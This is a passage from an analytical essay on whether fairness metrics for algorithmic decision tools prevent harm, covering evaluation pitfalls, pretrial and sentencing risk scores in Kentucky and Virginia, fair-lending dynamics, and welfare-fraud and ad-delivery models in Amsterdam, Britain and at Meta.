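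An auditor can sometimes correct the error by weighting. In the example, judges released three in eight of the harmless defendants whom the tool flagged in group A. If they released the other flagged defendants in that group at the same rate, the auditor can find that rate in the court's records and count each flagged defendant released from the group as 8/3 people. The 90 wrongly flagged defendants who were released then count as 240, the original number.

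This can't work if the decision maker rejected everyone of a certain kind. An auditor of the redlining bank described earlier could not tell from its records how many good borrowers it had turned away, because nobody in the south of the city ever got a loan. The bank observed repayments only from people it had approved, so its records would show that it had wrongly refused 0% of good borrowers of either race. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their assumptions about how people came to be in the data, because without them a comparison between groups may be invalid.

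### How a failing result becomes a passing one

An evaluator makes several choices before calculating a metric, and any of them can change the result, even when everyone acts in good faith. The hospital score passed or failed depending on which outcome the evaluator used. The choice of threshold can matter as much. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 40% of one group and 20% of another, and raising the threshold cuts these rates to 3% and 1%. The gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 2, but the first group's rate goes from twice the second's to three times. A vendor can truthfully report that the disparity shrank, even though a critic can just as truthfully report that it grew.

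Evaluators also choose which groups to compare. If a tool has false positive rates of 40% and 10% for two minorities of equal size, and 25% for the majority, combining the minorities makes the gap disappear. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues found errors cancelling out like this in the synthetic hospital data (*Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, 2026). They converted the commercial score into a prediction of chronic conditions, which averaged 1.35 per patient against a true figure of 1.36. But it predicted 0.78 too few for patients with high blood pressure and many earlier conditions, who accounted for a third of the records, and too many for everyone else.

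Black patients were more likely to be in the group whose illness the score underestimated, and within that group the score underestimated Black patients' conditions by 0.61 more than white patients'. These two problems may need different remedies, but a single comparison between Black and white patients would not separate them. Comparing only by race would also have missed that Modenesi and colleagues' own model, trained to predict cost, overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's.

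Changing the test data can make discrimination seem to disappear. Webster describes a study in which Sariola and colleagues used data from an experiment on age discrimination in hiring. After they equalised the base rates of the age groups, their models looked unbiased by the usual metrics. When they corrected the test data for the employers' discrimination, a gap of 10 percentage points remained, and in some conditions the apparent direction of the discrimination reversed.

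Finally, a small enough sample will hide almost any gap. With only 30 harmless defendants in each group, false positive rates of 40% and 20% would not differ significantly by the usual 5% standard. Modenesi and colleagues therefore set a minimum amount of data for each comparison and list the comparisons that fall short. In their audit of a score that predicts deaths in intensive care, they could not compare Hispanic and white patients because most of the Hispanic patients came from too few hospitals. If they had reported only that they found no ethnic gap, readers would not have known that this comparison was never made.

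## Do fair scores lead to fair outcomes once people act on them?

Even if a county's score predicts the right outcome and satisfies the county's chosen fairness definition, two groups can fare differently when someone turns the score into a recommendation, when a judge accepts or rejects that recommendation, and when defendants have to meet the judge's conditions. This is one reason Narayanan doubts that we can learn much about what happens to people from an algorithm's statistics. Researchers have studied each step in Kentucky, where courts have used pretrial scores since 1976.

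### From points to a recommendation

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the risk scale that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. Defendants received 7 points for already having a case pending and 2 each for earlier misdemeanour convictions, a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and having no verified local address. Other items brought the maximum to 24. Scores of 0 to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 or more as high. Judges heard only the risk label.

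In June 2011 a new state law recommended that judges release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail, the sum a defendant must pay to leave jail before trial. It made no recommendation about high-risk defendants. Someone with all four of the items above had 13 points and qualified for the recommendation. If that person also had no verified means of support, the total rose to 14 and the recommendation no longer applied.

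The position of this cut-off affected the racial gap. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studied the law's effects, and an earlier version (Albright, 2024) also compared them by race. White defendants were 10 percentage points more likely than Black defendants to be labeled low-risk. But the law treated low and moderate risk alike, so if judges had always followed it, the gap in release without money bail would have been only 3.3 points. If the legislature had recommended release for low-risk defendants alone, the gap in recommendations would have been about 10 points, with no change in any defendant's score.

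### Does a recommendation change what judges do?

Vendors sometimes answer criticism of a score by pointing out that a human makes the final decision. The company behind the hospital algorithm in the previous section said its recommendation was only one of many pieces of information doctors used. If decision-makers mostly ignore recommendations, the fairness of those recommendations may have little effect on outcomes.

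Kentucky judges could already see the risk labels before the law added recommendations. If the recommendations worked only by informing judges about risk, adding them should have changed nothing. Albright compared defendants just below the cut-off with those just above it, before and after the law. Before the law, being just below the cut-off, in the moderate category, raised the chance of release without money bail by 6.5 percentage points. Afterwards, it raised that chance by 12.7 points. The 6.2-point difference is large, since only 16% of defendants just above the cut-off got such a release.

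Some judges may have ignored the labels until the law required them to look, which would exaggerate the recommendation's effect. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions near the cut-off by 30% to 40%. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for people with no risk factors who faced only misdemeanour charges, although judges probably learned little about these people from the labels.

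Albright thinks the recommendation reduced the blame judges faced when someone they released committed a crime, because after the law they could share that blame with the legislature. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since some judges may simply have wanted to do what the legislature asked.

### The same advice in different courthouses

The recommendation did not help everyone equally. In Albright's 2024 analysis, the law raised release without money bail by 17.5 points for white defendants with low or moderate scores, and by 9.4 points for Black defendants with such scores. Before the law, the rates for the two groups had been nearly the same. Afterwards, Black defendants were 9.3 points less likely than white defendants to be released without money bail, almost three times the gap that strict compliance would have produced. (These estimates don't separate the recommendation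 from the new duty to look at the labels, and the 2025 version of the paper leaves out the analysis by race.)

Most of the racial difference in how judges responded to the recommendation came from differences between judges, not from the same judges following it for white defendants and rejecting it for Black ones. When Albright allowed each judge to have a different response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges whose share of Black defendants was 10 percentage points higher responded to the recommendation by about 4 points less.

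An invented state with two counties shows how this can happen. Every defendant has the same score, and each judge treats Black and white defendants identically:

| | County 1 | County 2 | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants | 900 | 300 | 1,200 |
| Black defendants | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Released without money bail before the law | 30% | 30% | 30% of each group |
| Released without money bail after the law | 50% | 35% | 46% of white, 39% of Black |

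The law creates a racial gap of about 7 points because more of the white defendants live where the judge follows the advice. An auditor who examined either judge alone would find no racial difference.

Megan Stevenson had reached a similar conclusion about Kentucky in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges who saw more white defendants became more lenient after the law, and no change in racial disparity remained once she accounted for differing trends across courts.

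Training judges to treat Black and white defendants alike would therefore do little in the invented state, because they already do. Persuading the judge in County 2 to follow the recommendation as often as the judge in County 1 would close the gap. Nobody knows exactly why the real judges differed. Albright suggests that a recommendation may protect judges less from political criticism in more racially mixed places, but judges there might also differ in experience or face more competitive elections.

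### From a bail decision to a jail cell

Whether a defendant goes home depends on more than the judge's bail decision. According to the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, full compliance with the Kentucky recommendations would have raised the release rate of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants by 37 percentage points. The actual rate rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. Release without money bail rose much more, probably because many defendants whom the law excused from paying would otherwise have paid and gone home. Stevenson found that even the change in bail practice faded as judges returned to their old habits.

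Kentucky also changed its tool in 2013, replacing its own scale with the Public Safety Assessment, a score developed by a private foundation and now common across the country. The Intercept (2020) reports that the switch had no effect on how many people Kentucky released or on racial disparities.

Pretrial outcomes can vary greatly by county. The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* found that the share of cases ending in release without money bail ranged from 5% in McCracken County to 68% in Martin County. When judges did set money bail, defendants paid it in 99% of cases in Hopkins County and 17% in Wolfe County, so the same order may briefly delay release in one county and lead to weeks in jail in another.

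McKay reports that police in Fayette County arrested Keith White in August 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which White could not pay, so he spent 83 days in jail before his trial. A richer defendant with the same score and bail could have left at once.

Green pointed out that time in jail can also raise a person's next score, because it makes conviction and job loss more likely. On Kentucky's 2011 scale, a first misdemeanour conviction added 2 points, losing a verified income added 1, and losing a settled address added 2. Someone who would otherwise score 9 at their next arrest could therefore score 14, and move from moderate to high risk. The new score might be accurate, because losing a job and a home may make people more likely to miss court. An auditor would then find no fault in the tool, even though the court's earlier decision had caused part of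 the risk.

### How much harm does detention have to prevent?

This affects where a court should set its threshold. Stevenson and Mayson's *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* (2022) reports the survey that led Narayanan to question whether any tool could justify detention. American law forbids courts to punish people before trial, so a court can't treat a defendant's suffering as less important than a victim's. The survey therefore asked people to weigh being jailed against being the victim of a crime, imagining that both happened to them. This removes the temptation to discount the suffering of strangers in jail.

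Suppose respondents consider a month in jail as bad as a robbery. If a court detains 20 people for a month, each with a 5% chance of committing a robbery in that time, it prevents one robbery on average and imposes 20 months of jail. By the respondents' standard, the court does 20 times as much harm as it prevents.

A 5% risk is so far below the risk needed to justify detention that moderate errors in the survey would not close the gap. Such errors are possible because most people have never been in jail and may misjudge what it is like. The comparison also leaves out benefits of detention other than preventing crimes against victims, such as making sure that defendants appear in court.

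### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began using a risk score at sentencing to divert low-risk, nonviolent offenders from jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compares eligible offenders with ineligible ones before and after the change. It also compares people on either side of the cut-off for a low-risk recommendation.

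The score influenced judges. People who just qualified for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than people who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But fewer than half of those recommended for diversion got it. Judges also gave longer sentences to people with higher scores, which offset the shorter sentences for others, so total incarceration did not fall. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that reoffending fell either.

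One reason is that judges were lenient with young defendants. Youth strongly predicts reoffending, so young defendants had high scores, but courts have traditionally treated youth as a reason for mercy. Using the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. In a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations, the increase was 15 percentage points. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

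The results on race are less clear. In their online appendix, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) compare defendants with the same score, the same sentence recommended by the state's guidelines and the same judge. Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer. The gap hardly changed when they also controlled for their own risk prediction, which included race, so differences in measured risk don't explain it.

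The score does not explain all of this difference, because Virginia's judges sentenced Black defendants more harshly before they had it. Stevenson and Doleac found no evidence that adopting the score widened the racial gap statewide, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence lengths for Black defendants. The gap did grow in the courts that responded most to the score, partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more willing to excuse a high score when the defendant was white.

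Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024) seems more favourable. It covers more than 50,000 Virginia convictions for drugs, fraud and larceny, and reports markedly less jail time and less reoffending, although judges appeared to apply the advice in ways that disadvantaged Black offenders. The two studies may be compatible on jail time, because people with a low-risk recommendation can spend less time in jail while people without one spend more. Only a comparison that includes both groups would show that the total had not changed.

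Judges may also interpret the same score differently depending on the defendant. In an experiment by Jennifer Skeem and colleagues (abstract reprinted by Giving Compass), 340 judges with sentencing experience considered a hypothetical case. Risk information made them less likely to incarcerate a relatively affluent defendant and more likely to incarcerate a relatively poor one. Judges might think a risky defendant needs treatment if they are well-off but incarceration if they are poor.

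### When is an override a mistake?

If judges create disparities by departing from the advice, a county might be tempted to make the advice binding. Departures are common. *Judging Risk*, in the California Law Review, cites a federal judge's finding that judges in Harris County, Texas, departed from release recommendations as much as 66% of the time.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the best evidence on whether overrides improve decisions. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who had a risk score but could overrule it. Strict judges have fewer defendants who miss court or get arrested again because they release fewer people, so the paper compares each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, it estimates how many of the 70% with the lowest scores would have missed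 court or been arrested again if released.

Nobody knows how the people in jail would have behaved if released, which is the selective labels problem from the previous section. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so judges saw similar defendants and released different shares of them. Angelova and colleagues used the differences between stricter and more lenient judges to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

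On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, while the other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. Nearly 70% of judges made overrides no better than random ones. The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, politics and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less accurate judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race.

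So a rule forbidding overrides would probably improve the average decision in this city, but it would also stop the best judges from using what they know. A county could instead measure each judge's record and restrict only the judges whose overrides did harm, though it would need many cases per judge to do this reliably.

A judge's overrides can also look like errors when the judge is pursuing another goal. A Virginia judge who spares a 19-year-old with a high score may know that the risk is high. This objection applies less to the bail decisions that Angelova and colleagues studied, because the law in that city required judges to consider only the risk of missed court dates and new crimes. They also found similar results within groups defined by age, race and education, so mercy towards the young does not explain them.

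A score that outperforms judges in one place may not do so in another. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on racial differences in them, though it may have widened the difference between men and women. A later analysis by Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the score would have made decisions less accurate. The trial has a stronger design than the Kentucky and Virginia studies, but it covers only one county.

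### Loans that lower credit scores

Some effects take longer to appear than a jail stay. In *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (2018), Lydia Liu and colleagues asked what happens to borrowers after a bank satisfies a fairness definition. In their example, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. If p is the probability of repayment, the expected change is:

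75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150

A loan raises a borrower's score on average only if p, their chance of repaying, is above two thirds. A borrower with a 90% chance of repaying gains 52.5 points on average, while one with a 50% chance loses 37.5.

Suppose a default costs the bank four times what it earns from a repaid loan. The bank then makes money only on people with at least an 80% chance of repaying. Consider a group of 1,000 applicants, of whom 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. Left to itself, the bank lends only to the first 200. To satisfy demographic parity, it must match its approval rate for a better-off group, so the effect on this group depends on that rate:

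| Approval rate in the better-off group | Loans to this group | Average change in this group's scores |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | +10.5 |
| 40% | 400 | +14.3 |
| 60% | 600 | +6.8 |
| 80% | 800 | −0.8 |

Parity at 40% helps the group because the extra loans go to people with a 75% chance of repaying, who are less profitable for the bank but gain from borrowing. Parity at 60% leaves the group's scores lower than if the bank had ignored fairness, and parity at 80% lowers them below where they started. An auditor who checked only approval rates would find perfect parity in every case.

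The result depends on strong assumptions. One is that the bank knows each person's true chance of repaying. If it underestimates one group's chances, a parity rule may lead it to approve people it should have approved anyway, and Liu and colleagues found that this kind of measurement error makes fairness rules more likely to help. The example also considers only credit scores. Someone who fails to repay a loan may still have used it to buy a car they needed to get to work, and may have turned to a more expensive lender if the bank had refused them.

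The analysis also stops after one round of lending, even though a fall in someone's score affects their next application. In *Fairness Is Not Static* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues simulated repeated decisions using toy models of lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention. They showed that studying a single step gives an incomplete picture of long-term consequences. Their work supports Liu and colleagues' general warning but makes it harder to say whether parity would help or harm a particular group. That depends on how scores, applicants and lenders respond over many rounds, which a lender could learn only by following real borrowers.

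### Compared with what?

Not every disparity that follows the use of a score should be blamed on the score, since people who decide without one also treat groups differently. Stevenson and Doleac argue that the effect of a biased score depends on the practice it replaces. If judges on their own overestimate the risk that Black defendants pose, a less biased score may be an improvement.

There is good reason to think judges make such errors. Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2018), in *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, describe a way to detect them. An unbiased judge releases people up to the same level of risk, whatever their race, so the riskiest white defendants the judge releases should miss court or be arrested as often as the riskiest Black defendants released. If the white defendants do so more often, the judge has been holding Black defendants to a stricter standard. Comparing only these borderline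 cases avoids the problem with Hedden's two rooms of coins, where the averages differed because one room had more clear cases. Stevenson and Doleac cite this research as part of the substantial evidence of racial bias in human predictions.

A judge's colleagues can also affect the outcome of a case. *Can Racial Diversity among Judges Affect Sentencing Outcomes?* analysed about 20 years of felony cases from a large American court system. As the share of Black judges in a courthouse rose, white judges became less likely to incarcerate Black defendants. No defendant could contest this influence, and few would know about it.

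Stevenson and Doleac also cite a 2018 simulation by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, in which an algorithm that made pretrial detention decisions could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people, and could also reduce racial disparities. But the simulation replaced judges with the algorithm, which American courts almost never do. A county considering a score should compare its judges' current decisions with the decisions they would make after seeing the score.

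The results of that comparison can vary by state. Kentucky's reform created a racial gap where there had been almost none, while Virginia's score left an existing gap roughly unchanged. Both results depended on how judges had been deciding cases before, so an auditor who examined only the scores and later arrests could not have predicted either one.

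## What happened when organisations acted on fairness metrics?

Kentucky and Virginia had already adopted their scores when researchers measured the disparities. Other organisations have measured fairness while they could still change or abandon a tool. Their responses help to test Narayanan's claim that the algorithmic fairness movement, a coalition of researchers, journalists and civil rights groups that formed in the early 2010s, has been "only minimally effective" at preventing harm from automated decisions.

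He acknowledges some exceptions. Meta changed how it delivers certain advertisements, Amazon scrapped its biased CV screener, and a British police force changed a risk tool over concerns that it flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. He thinks such cases are rare because most algorithmic harms have causes that a fairness metric can't address, such as a broken institution, the lack of an appeals process or a political dispute about redistribution.

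Meta's change is one of the best-documented cases of an organisation acting on a fairness metric. The other two cases below come from welfare agencies that tested their own models. One agency stopped using its model after testing, and the other kept using it.

### Amsterdam's welfare model

In Amsterdam a caseworker checks each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit their home. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these cases. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city began designing a model called Smart Check in 2019 to take over the caseworker's screening. Officials wanted to investigate fewer people and to find errors in a larger share of the applications they investigated.

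Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported the article jointly. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model and ran tests for them on its own data. The city's data scientists had trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses. They left out gender, nationality and age.

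The city then had to choose a fairness definition. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives results for the original model that show how much depended on this choice:

| Wrongly flagged applicants as a share of | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| Everyone in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
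| Everyone who did not warrant investigation (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

Amsterdam chose the metric in the middle row, which it called the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It rejected the metric in the top row, a form of predictive parity, because it considered that metric too focused on the model's efficiency.

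The city's definition is more lenient here than equal false positive rates, though the two are easy to confuse. On these figures, 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch applicants did not warrant investigation. If the city had wrongly flagged 13.7% of all applicants in each group, it would have met its definition while flagging 34% of the non-Dutch applicants who did not warrant investigation, compared with 26% of such Dutch applicants.

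Even by the lenient definition, the model did badly in its first test. The city ran it on recent applications and had experts re-examine those it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

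The city also ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers were biased too, but in the opposite direction, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch nationals.

To correct the model, the data scientists reweighted its training data. They gave less weight to past applications that had warranted investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for applications that had not warranted investigation. This weakened the link in the data between warranting investigation and having characteristics common among non-Western applicants. After retraining, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share.

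The correction widened gaps that the city's chosen metric did not measure. The gap in the top row of the table grew, as one would expect from the impossibility results. The city had not checked how the model treated parents, and Lighthouse Reports also found that the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people, and that reweighting widened this gap.

Between June and August 2023, the city used the corrected model on nearly 1,600 live applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. The model also led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted investigation.

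Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have corrected the number of investigations by raising the threshold, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Part of the gap between men and women may have been chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 of the men and 146 of the women, which is 22% more. Even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag men and women, a gap of at least that size would appear about one time in twelve. But a pilot of that size could not prove that the model was fair either. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

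He and others wanted about another year to improve it, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have found it very hard to justify a pilot with so much bias. The city estimates it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

This is a real success for fairness metrics. Without them, the city might have judged the model by its accuracy, which had seemed 20% better than the caseworkers' in internal tests. The city measured bias three times, and the last measurement helped end the project before the model came into routine use.

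But the people the model would have scored had objected to it for reasons that improving the metric could not address. Amsterdam's Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, first heard about Smart Check in autumn 2021. Its criticism led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 the council still wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so scoring everyone was disproportionate. The city could have met its own fairness definition by wrongly investigating 1% of every group or 20%, but the council objected to the size of that share and questioned the city's right to impose it.

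Stopping the pilot also left applicants to be assessed by caseworkers, whose decisions the city had already found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the old process was also a decision. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member of the council, said her group had always considered that process discriminatory. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

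### The British model that stayed in use

People who claim Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes, can ask for an advance before their first payment. In 2020 the National Audit Office reported about 100,000 fraudulent claims for advances over 18 months. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) responded partly with a machine learning model that scores each request. Staff review the requests it scores as high-risk and decide whether to pay.

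DWP analysed the model's fairness in February 2024. *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, reports that the department told Parliament only that the results presented no immediate concerns. The charity obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic examined, including age, disability, marital status and nationality. DWP promised to publish such analyses after MPs on the Public Accounts Committee criticised it.

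The first, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), compares groups on two ratios. One is how often the model referred a group's requests to staff, relative to a comparison group, which is a test of demographic parity. The other is how often staff then refused the referred requests, which is a test of predictive parity. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral. Its main results for April 2024 to March 2025 were:

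| Group (comparison group) | Referred by the model | Referral correct | DWP's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 (35 to 44) | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 45 to 54 (35 to 44) | 1.35 | 0.86 | Needs attention |
| Aged 55 to 65 (35 to 44) | 2.80 | 0.58 | Needs attention |
| Non-UK nationals (UK nationals) | 2.27 | 0.97 | Needs attention |
| Couples (single claimants) | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
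| Reported an illness (did not) | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

(The model referred people aged 66 and over 49 times as often as the comparison group, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.)

The results for people aged 55 to 65 are the most worrying. The model referred them nearly three times as often and was right about them just over half as often.

DWP regards a result as good if both ratios are above one or both are below one, because it thinks the model should refer a group more often when its referrals are more often correct. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below one. But if staff refused 40% of the single claimants whom the model referred, they would refuse fewer than 10% of the couples it referred, which would clearly violate predictive parity.

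For non-UK nationals, by contrast, the model comes very close to satisfying predictive parity. Northpointe could have used that result to defend the model, but the same result counts as a problem under DWP's rule.

The result for nationality would clearly fail Amsterdam's definition of fairness. Referrals were about equally likely to be correct in both groups, so the model wrongly referred at least 2.27 times as large a share of non-UK nationals as of UK nationals. The equivalent ratio for Amsterdam's first model was about 1.3 for Dutch citizenship and nearly 2 for non-Western nationality, and the team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't correct the disparity.

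DWP kept its model and promised to retrain it. It argued that a human always makes the decision, that the model finds fraud about three times as well as random checks, and that when a referral delays a legitimate request, the claimant typically waits only one extra day. The last point is a fair reason for treating the two cities' results differently, because a day's delay is usually much less serious than a visit from an investigator. But one day is the median, so up to half of those claimants may have waited longer, and people ask for advances because they need money quickly.

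The analysis can't show how many legitimate claimants were refused, because DWP's method records a success for the model even when staff wrongly reject a request. The department doesn't tell staff that the model made the referral, and it mixes in some low-risk requests so that they can't assume every case is suspicious. These sensible precautions make wrongful rejections less likely, but they don't measure how many still occur.

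DWP also could not test for most kinds of discrimination. British equality law protects nine characteristics, and the department had enough data for only one, age. Too few of the people the model referred had answered the optional questions about the others. The department says that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although section 9 of the Equality Act defines race to include nationality.

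The model's benefits turned out to be modest. Schofield, the department's most senior official, wrote in a letter to MPs that it had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through the rejection of about 7,000 requests (*DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, 2025). According to Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, the model profiles around a million people a year. If that held throughout the three years, staff rejected roughly one request in 400 because of the model. Schofield added that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. Still, a claimant deciding whether the disparities were worth tolerating would want to know the size of the model's benefits, which no fairness metric includes.

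The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry in August 2026. Its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), says that DWP showed the IMA, partly through classified information, that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. The IMA was also satisfied with the department's other safeguards. But excluding nationality from the inputs is weak reassurance when the department's own figures show that the model refers non-UK nationals more than twice as often.

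In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, and with what results for each protected characteristic. In the reply, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the minister gave no rates and said that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model to choose which existing claims staff should review.

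### Meta's advertisements

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see the advertisement, and Meta's software then selects which of those people are shown it. The US Department of Justice alleged that this process discriminated in housing, and Meta settled the case in June 2022. It agreed to change how it delivered housing advertisements and volunteered to do the same for job and credit advertisements.

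The result was the Variance Reduction System, which Meta announced in January 2023. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) explains that the system aims to bring the demographics of the people who see an advertisement closer to those of its eligible audience. If half of the eligible audience are women, about half of the people who see the advertisement should be women. Under the settlement, the difference between the two groups, called variance, is measured for sex and race. Meta meets its target if variance falls below a set threshold for a large enough share of housing advertisements.

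*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) examines both this target and the system, using only tools available to any advertiser. It shows that Meta could meet the target without giving anyone better access to housing.

One reason is that the settlement counts impressions, the number of times an advertisement appears, rather than the number of people who see it. In an example from Ebadolahi (2025), *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an advertisement shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

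Meta could also reduce the disparity by showing an advertisement less often to the overrepresented group. Suppose that half of the eligible audience are women, but 800 of an advertisement's 1,000 impressions go to men. Removing 600 of the men's impressions would leave 200 for each sex without making any woman better off.

The target also gives every advertisement equal weight, regardless of how many impressions it receives. If Meta corrected 90 advertisements with 1,000 impressions each and ignored 10 with a million each, it would have covered 90% of the advertisements but less than 1% of the impressions.

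The settlement allows these things, and the evaluation does not establish that Meta did them deliberately. In the evaluation's experiments with real advertisements, variance fell, as Meta had promised, but the cost of reaching each person rose, so the same budget reached fewer people. Suppose a landlord's budget used to reach 600 men and 400 women, and the cost per person rises by a quarter. The budget now reaches 800 people. Even if exactly half are women, the advertisement reaches no more women than before, and 200 fewer men.

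Imana and colleagues tested an alternative that reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less, so fairness didn't require advertisers to pay more. A settlement that had set a target for how many people Meta reached in each group would have given the company a reason to look for an alternative like this.

The settlement still made a company change a system that affects which homes and jobs people hear about, something researchers and campaigners could not have achieved by publishing disparities alone. Outsiders could also confirm that the disparity shrank. The target did not cover what happened after people saw an advertisement, such as whether they applied for the flat or got it.

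The change was also narrow, covering only advertisements that the advertiser identifies as being for housing, employment or credit. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024), in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination*, found evidence of racial discrimination in how Meta delivered advertisements for real schools, which the system does not cover.

### A scandal that parity would not have prevented

Amsterdam's officials were cautious partly because of the national government's experience with an algorithm. In 2019 the Dutch public learned that the authorities had used it to look for fraud in childcare benefits. According to the Pulitzer Center, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Families fell into debt, and some into poverty.

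The authorities could have used a fairness metric to detect the problem, since the accusations fell so heavily on one part of the population. But if they had responded by spreading the same number of false accusations evenly across the population, the error rates would have matched and nearly 35,000 families would still have faced demands for money they did not owe. Those families needed the explanations and appeals that Narayanan finds missing from such systems.

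### Is "minimally effective" a fair verdict?

Amsterdam officials gave up a project they had worked on for four years, largely because it failed a fairness test. That is enough to refute the cynical view that organisations only ever use such tests for show. Narayanan's claim is more moderate, and harder to test, because it is about how much harm the whole fairness movement has prevented.

Even a random sample of three cases could not establish that. If acting on a metric greatly improved people's lives half of the time, three randomly chosen cases would still all disappoint about one time in eight. These three are also far from random, because people know about them only through a city's unusual openness, a charity's use of freedom of information law, and legal action by the Justice Department. The record would look better if it included the hospital score, whose manufacturer helped to test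 a repair after researchers showed that its target was flawed.

The most successful uses of fairness metrics may be the hardest to find, because a developer who fixes a gap before launch has no scandal to report. Other organisations never check for gaps. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and the French social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its own model. If most agencies are like these two, the fairness movement may have prevented little harm because few organisations use its methods, rather than because the methods fail. Narayanan's evidence doesn't distinguish between these explanations, which call for different remedies.

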